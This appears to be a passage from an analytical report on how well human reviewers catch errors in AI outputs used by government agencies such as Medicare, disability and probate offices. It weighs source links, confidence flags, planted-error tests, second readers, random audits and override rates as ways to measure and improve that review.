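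The companies whose clinicians review the AI's output also have a financial reason to agree with a denial, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for a requested procedure. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but EFF found that poor scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce a company's pay by only 5 to 10 percent. Federal adjudicators have no such stake, although targets for the number of cases closed can also reward them for accepting the AI's output unchanged.

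Requiring review only for denials leaves wrongful approvals unchecked. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was not ready and said it would automatically approve every request until it was. This helped patients get their procedures, but neither AI nor a clinician was judging whether they needed them.

According to Hanson, GAO concluded in May that the document launching the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect. GAO concluded this even though the program's rules require a human clinician to review every denial.

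Hanson also notes that the letters do not show whether any patient lost necessary care. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy, but its list of the records it has received mentions audit procedures and quality measures and no accuracy tests. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages in October. Counting the AI errors that clinicians caught would require the AI's first recommendation on each request, the clinician's decision, and an independent judgment of the correct answer.

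### Why summaries may be harder to check than scores

Most of these reviewers saw a specific score or answer that they could question. A call worker who sees a score of 3 can ask whether the report sounds that mild. A caseworker can compare the chatbot's answer with the rule as they remember it. But the disability examiner's AI summary left out the specialist's report, so the examiner had no incorrect statement to question.

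Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, an examiner who starts with the summary may also know nothing else about the claimant.

Over-reliance on a summary is also harder to measure than over-reliance on a score. A system can record whether staff accept or override a score, and researchers can later compare those decisions with the correct scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues used such records to study a fault that nobody had noticed at the time. When an examiner bases a decision on an incomplete summary, someone has to reread the whole file to discover the problem, as VA's auditors did when they found a blood pressure reading missing from a summary sheet.

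Medical research suggests that such omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that looks for important facts missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. For each of 25 summaries, the software listed the ten most likely omissions, and two doctors independently judged whether each one mattered. The doctors agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and on an average of nearly three per summary.

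The true figures could be higher, because the doctors considered only ten candidates per summary. The figures are also uncertain, because the doctors often disagreed. At least one of them thought that 141 of the 250 candidates mattered, but both thought so for only 71. What counts as an omission also depends on what the reader needs. A hospital doctor may not need a remark about how long the patient can sit, but it could decide a disability claim. Doctors leave things out of their own summaries too, and these results do not show whether AI does so more often.

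*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the best available test of whether people catch wrong statements more easily than missing ones. In that experiment, by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

This result counts against the idea that omissions are uniquely hard for people to see, but the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. A message to a patient is also short, and a physician has a good idea of what it should contain. Omissions could be harder to catch than false statements in a 900-page medical file, because a reader can search the file for a stated fact but wouldn't know to look for one that was left out. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on files of that length.

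AI reviewers seem to be especially weak at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, language models that checked clinical notes were much worse at noticing what was missing than at checking what was there, and five different attempts to fix this did not make them reliable. An agency could not safely assume that a second model would find what the first left out. More specialized software may do better. The tool in *OmitEHR* found at least one omission that both doctors confirmed in twice as many summaries as a general language model did.

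How the AI presents its findings also seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of help. When AI highlighted the important passages in the original document, the students finished 30 percent sooner with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries did not improve their speed or the quality of their work. This is only one experiment, and its documents were far shorter than most disability files, for which a summary could save more time.

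The default-judgment trial may therefore be better evidence about extraction than about summaries. Its AI answered narrow questions, such as the date of the last payment, and took the reader to the relevant page. The law also specified what every file had to contain, so the student knew to look for proof that the company owned the debt and could see when it was missing.

A probate specialist has a similar advantage with a missing death certificate, because every file needs one, but not with a missing child.

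## What makes human review catch errors?

Reviewers catch more AI errors when they can check a fact quickly against its source and have time to do so. Most measures that help reviewers catch wrong facts do little to help them notice missing ones. An agency can't know how much its reviewers miss unless it tests them. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that governments have relied on human oversight without evidence from such tests.

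### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. One is that the policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, although research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice and override good advice, so letting them override a weak tool does not make it sound. Green doubts that training or better screen design would solve the problem.

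A promise of oversight also makes a faulty tool easier to adopt. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who signed. VA's lawyers reasoned similarly when they saw little risk in its blood pressure summaries because raters had to review all the evidence anyway.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it. Before launching eNativeTrust, for example, Interior would have had to show how many planted errors its probate specialists caught.

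Two well-known failures fit this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025). In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were responsible for checking automated debt notices, but their targets were based on how many notices they sent out.

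EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one, and tended to put their employer's interests first. A reviewer may therefore notice a problem but have little reason to act on it.

### Compared with what?

One reply to Green is that people also make mistakes without AI. The Los Angeles court that approved all six defective requests in a sample of debt cases relied on human review alone. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that two people selecting studies for a literature review overlooked a relevant study that two language models both found.

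Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree with Green that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. But they think oversight can work if an agency doesn't leave it all to the person checking each file. In a probate office, a specialist would correct a wrong date in one file. An analyst reviewing thousands of files might notice that the software often misreads one state's certificates, and have the developers fix it. A compliance officer would check that the office followed the rules.

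In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

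*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so these results don't establish what would happen in a benefits office. Still, the results make it hard to argue that people can't catch AI errors at all. Green's demand for evidence is easier to defend, because a reviewer's value depends on numbers that differ between offices.

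Suppose software prepares 1,000 files and makes a material error, one that could change the decision, in 50 of them. Assume that staff working without AI would make material errors in 20.

| | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with reviewers who catch 80% | 40 | 10 |
| AI, with reviewers who catch 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Staff without AI | Not applicable | 20 |

AI halves the number of errors when the better reviewers check its work, but adds 10 when the weaker ones do. Reviewers would have to catch 60 percent of the AI's errors to match staff working without AI. If those staff made errors in 40 files, though, AI would reduce errors even with the weaker reviewers.

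The table leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of the 950 correct files, they add nine or ten errors, which cancels almost all of the better reviewers' advantage.

### Reading the papers before the AI output

Reviewers who read the source documents before the AI output can form their own view, so they are more likely to notice when the output is wrong. They can also notice what it leaves out. A specialist who goes through all the widow's papers before seeing the software's list will open the adoption decree, whatever its label.

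The evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research on one-off decisions in which withholding the AI's recommendation, or making people commit to an answer first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures meant to force more careful thought failed. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered before seeing the AI's output, and some still abandoned correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

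*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that committing to an answer can also make a reviewer more attached to a mistaken first view.

The main drawback is that reading the whole file takes the time that the summary is supposed to save. People may do that work even when nobody asks them to. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI grader started by grading all the tests themselves.

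An agency could require reviewers to start by reading only the most important documents. A probate specialist might read the family history and certificates and list the likely heirs before opening the completeness check. A disability examiner could start with the application and the latest specialist reports. This first reading would take minutes rather than hours, but it would miss a decisive remark elsewhere in the file.

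### Links to the source page

Linking each extracted fact to the page it came from makes checking easier. In a small user study described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), people who got an AI answer without supporting passages often fell back on keyword searches, which work badly when the word appears throughout a long document. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task, as it clearly is when a reviewer can follow a link to a death certificate.

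But reviewers can look at the right page and still miss the error. In the data-labeling experiment described in the previous section (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*), 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with the original table on the same screen. They caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted.

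Mistaking the registrar's date for the date of death resembles the wrong-cell error. Misjudging whether an adoption record qualifies a child as an heir is closer to the rule-based error. Trained probate staff should apply the rules better than people recruited online for a short paid task, but seeing the page won't be enough for a reviewer who doesn't know the law.

Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda's physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own doubts may have influenced how they rated the citations. Still, *HoT* (2025) found a similar pattern among 63 students. Highlighting the supporting facts helped them check answers about 15 seconds faster but made them more inclined to believe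 the answers were right.

Links from each fact to its source take the reviewer almost no effort to use. The agency has to pay for software that records where each fact came from and test whether the links are accurate. Each link should open the document at the right passage, with enough surrounding text to show, for example, that a certificate has two dates. Links don't help a reviewer find a report that the summary left out.

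### Confidence flags

A flag shows reviewers which outputs need the most attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and numerical rating based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

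This is one of the more promising results, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial also can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure caused the effect.

Flagging some files could make reviewers careless with the rest. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 files, including 40 of the 50 with errors. Reviewers who check every flagged file perfectly but approve the rest unchecked will miss 10 files with errors. If the software flags only 20 of the 50, they will miss 30. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, similarly argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

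Agencies would need to test the flags on their own files and keep checking some unflagged ones, because a language model's confidence in its next word does not measure whether its conclusion is right. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In the first example, 60 of the 100 flagged files contain no errors.

### Giving reasons for acceptance

Software often lets reviewers accept an output with one click but asks them for a correction or explanation if they reject it, which makes accepting easier. When Beck's participants had to type a correction, they rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

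Requiring a short reason for both accepting and rejecting the AI's reading would make the two choices take more similar effort. To accept a birth date, for example, the specialist might have to select the certificate that supports it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting as one of the measures that have reduced over-reliance. It also describes a trade-off in which stricter measures improve decisions but make the software less pleasant to use.

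If a file has 20 extracted facts and each reason takes 15 seconds to write, requiring a reason for every fact adds five minutes per file, or about 83 hours over 1,000 files. Staff may soon start pasting "matches document" into every box. Reviewers should instead give reasons only for facts that could change the result, such as a child's parentage or the date a disability began. They should also record on the form how they looked for missing evidence, because they can justify accepting three names without checking whether a fourth is missing.

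### Planted errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that inserts images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of real bags. The software tells screeners at once whether they found the threat and records the result. This gives them practice spotting threats they would otherwise almost never see, which matters because people are more likely to miss rare targets.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied the method at a large European airport, where screeners missed 11.7 percent of the inserted threats. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The researchers estimated that the miss rate would rise to 12.8 percent without the badly aligned images, so these images made the test only slightly too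 easy.

A benefits agency could do the same with copies of closed files. It might change a birth year in one file and, in another, remove a specialist's report from the AI summary but leave it in the records. Omissions are essential to the test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting errors in psychology papers. The first set was too easy, and making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

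Planting errors in test files measures the share of errors reviewers catch, so it can distinguish an office that catches 80 percent from one that catches 40 percent. The agency has to pay people to write realistic tests and must make sure that no test error ends up in a live case. If each of 50 examiners reviews one two-hour test file a month, the program takes 100 staff hours a month. Twelve results a year are too few to judge one examiner fairly, but the 600 results from all the examiners would give a good picture of the office.

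### Second readers

If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors independently, together they will miss 2 of the 50 errors. If each catches 40 percent, they will miss 18. However, if both read the same incomplete summary, they may miss the same report, and the second review then adds nothing. Beck and colleagues note that when reviewers have all seen the same AI suggestions, their agreement can make the work look better than it is.

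The second reader should therefore start from the original documents without seeing the AI output or the first reader's conclusion. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends independent checks by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, and a formal way to resolve disagreements.

This roughly doubles the cost of review, so an agency might reserve it for cases where a single fact decides the outcome. Interior could use it for interests under 5 percent, where the oldest eligible child may inherit the whole share.

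An AI second reader is cheaper than a human one, but it may also miss errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a language model checked data that people had extracted from research papers. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped, even citing page numbers for them. Newer models are much stronger, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models catch surprisingly different errors. Using a second model from another company is therefore sensible, as long as its approval doesn't replace a person's check.

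### Random audits

An audit estimates how many errors remain after review. Auditors draw finished files at random and decide them again from the original records. The sample has to include files that the software marked complete, and approvals as well as denials.

Suppose 2 percent of finished files are wrong and the auditors spot every error in the files they check. The chance that one random file is correct is 0.98, so the chance that *n* files are all correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 148 files, this is just over 5 percent. For 149 it is 4.9 percent, which leaves a 95.1 percent chance of finding at least one error. The agency therefore needs 149 files. (Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the general formula.)

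If the audit finds no errors in 149 files, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 2 percent, but not that it is zero. If auditors spot only half the errors, they need to check 299 files and find none to have the same confidence.

Finding an error doesn't reveal much about the reviewers either. In the earlier example, the better reviewers left errors in 1 percent of files and the weaker ones in 3 percent. An audit of 149 files would find at least one error about 78 percent of the time in the better reviewers' office and 99 percent of the time in the weaker reviewers' office. The number of errors is more useful, averaging 1.5 in the first office and 4.5 in the second, but chance could still bring the two counts close together.

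At four hours a file, 149 files would take one person 596 hours, or about 15 working weeks. Finding missing heirs would take longer, because auditors would also have to search birth records and old probate files.

### Training and time to check

General training in AI seems to offer limited protection against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received AI recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

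Training should cover the errors that a particular tool makes, using real examples. Making staff suspicious of everything would create a different problem, because the participants in Beck's experiment who distrusted AI also rejected more correct figures. Twenty hours of training for 100 examiners would take 2,000 staff hours, not counting refresher courses.

Even a well-trained reviewer needs time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research, lists time pressure among the factors that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

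Lijo's mathematical model gives a rough idea of how many more errors reviewers might catch with a limit. In the model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find one. If *κ* is five minutes, a reviewer needs about 2.6 minutes a file to catch 40 percent of errors and about eight minutes to catch 80 percent. Over 1,000 files, the longer review takes about 91 more hours and catches 20 more errors, or roughly four and a half hours for each additional error.

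That looks small compared with the harm of a wrongly denied disability claim. But the model assumes that the reviewer can find the error by looking longer, and a reviewer can't find a child that way if no document in the file mentions the child. A caseload limit also makes other people wait longer unless the agency hires more staff, and OHA has lost most of its probate staff.

### What an override rate can't show

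Agencies can't judge review only by how often staff change the AI's output, because that rate doesn't show how many errors staff miss. Two offices could each review 1,000 outputs and override 20, even if one missed many more errors than the other.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 20 | 100 |
| AI errors corrected | 19 | 19 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
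| AI errors left | 1 | 81 |

An office with a good tool and alert reviewers can have the same override rate as one with a poor tool and passive reviewers. A low rate can also mean that managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland. A high rate might reflect careful reviewers, a bad tool or staff who distrust everything.

Beck and colleagues use two measures that distinguish these cases. The first is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, which is 5 percent in Office A and 81 percent in Office B. The second is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, which is about 0.1 percent in both. Calculating them requires independently determining the right answer for a random sample of outputs, including those that nobody overrode. Planting errors is a less laborious way to estimate the first measure, if the planted errors resemble the tool's real mistakes.

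Chanda and colleagues compare each person's answer before and after seeing the AI's output. An agency could do this for a small sample of files to learn how often reviewers correct a mistake after seeing the output and how often they abandon a correct decision.

### The records an agency would need

A completed checklist can show that an agency has a review procedure, but not that reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes a similar point about the EU's AI law, whose demand for effective oversight is hard to test by traditional methods. To show that its review works, an agency would need to keep:

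- the AI's original output, the software version, and any links or confidence flags the reviewer saw;
- the reviewer's decision, changes and reasons, including reasons for accepting important facts;
- a log of which source documents the reviewer opened, when, and whether this was before or after seeing the AI output;
- the results of planted tests, with wrong facts and omissions counted separately;
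- audit results, including how the agency chose the files and what evidence the auditors searched;
- error rates for similar files that staff prepared without AI;
- caseloads and time spent on each file, so that the agency can see whether errors rise when staff are busy;
- what the agency changed after finding a problem, and who was responsible for deciding.

Agencies need to limit access to the logs, because they contain personal data and could be used to punish employees for working carefully. Agencies also need to keep the logs for as long as someone can reopen the case, which in probate can be decades longer than Interior generally has to keep its access logs.
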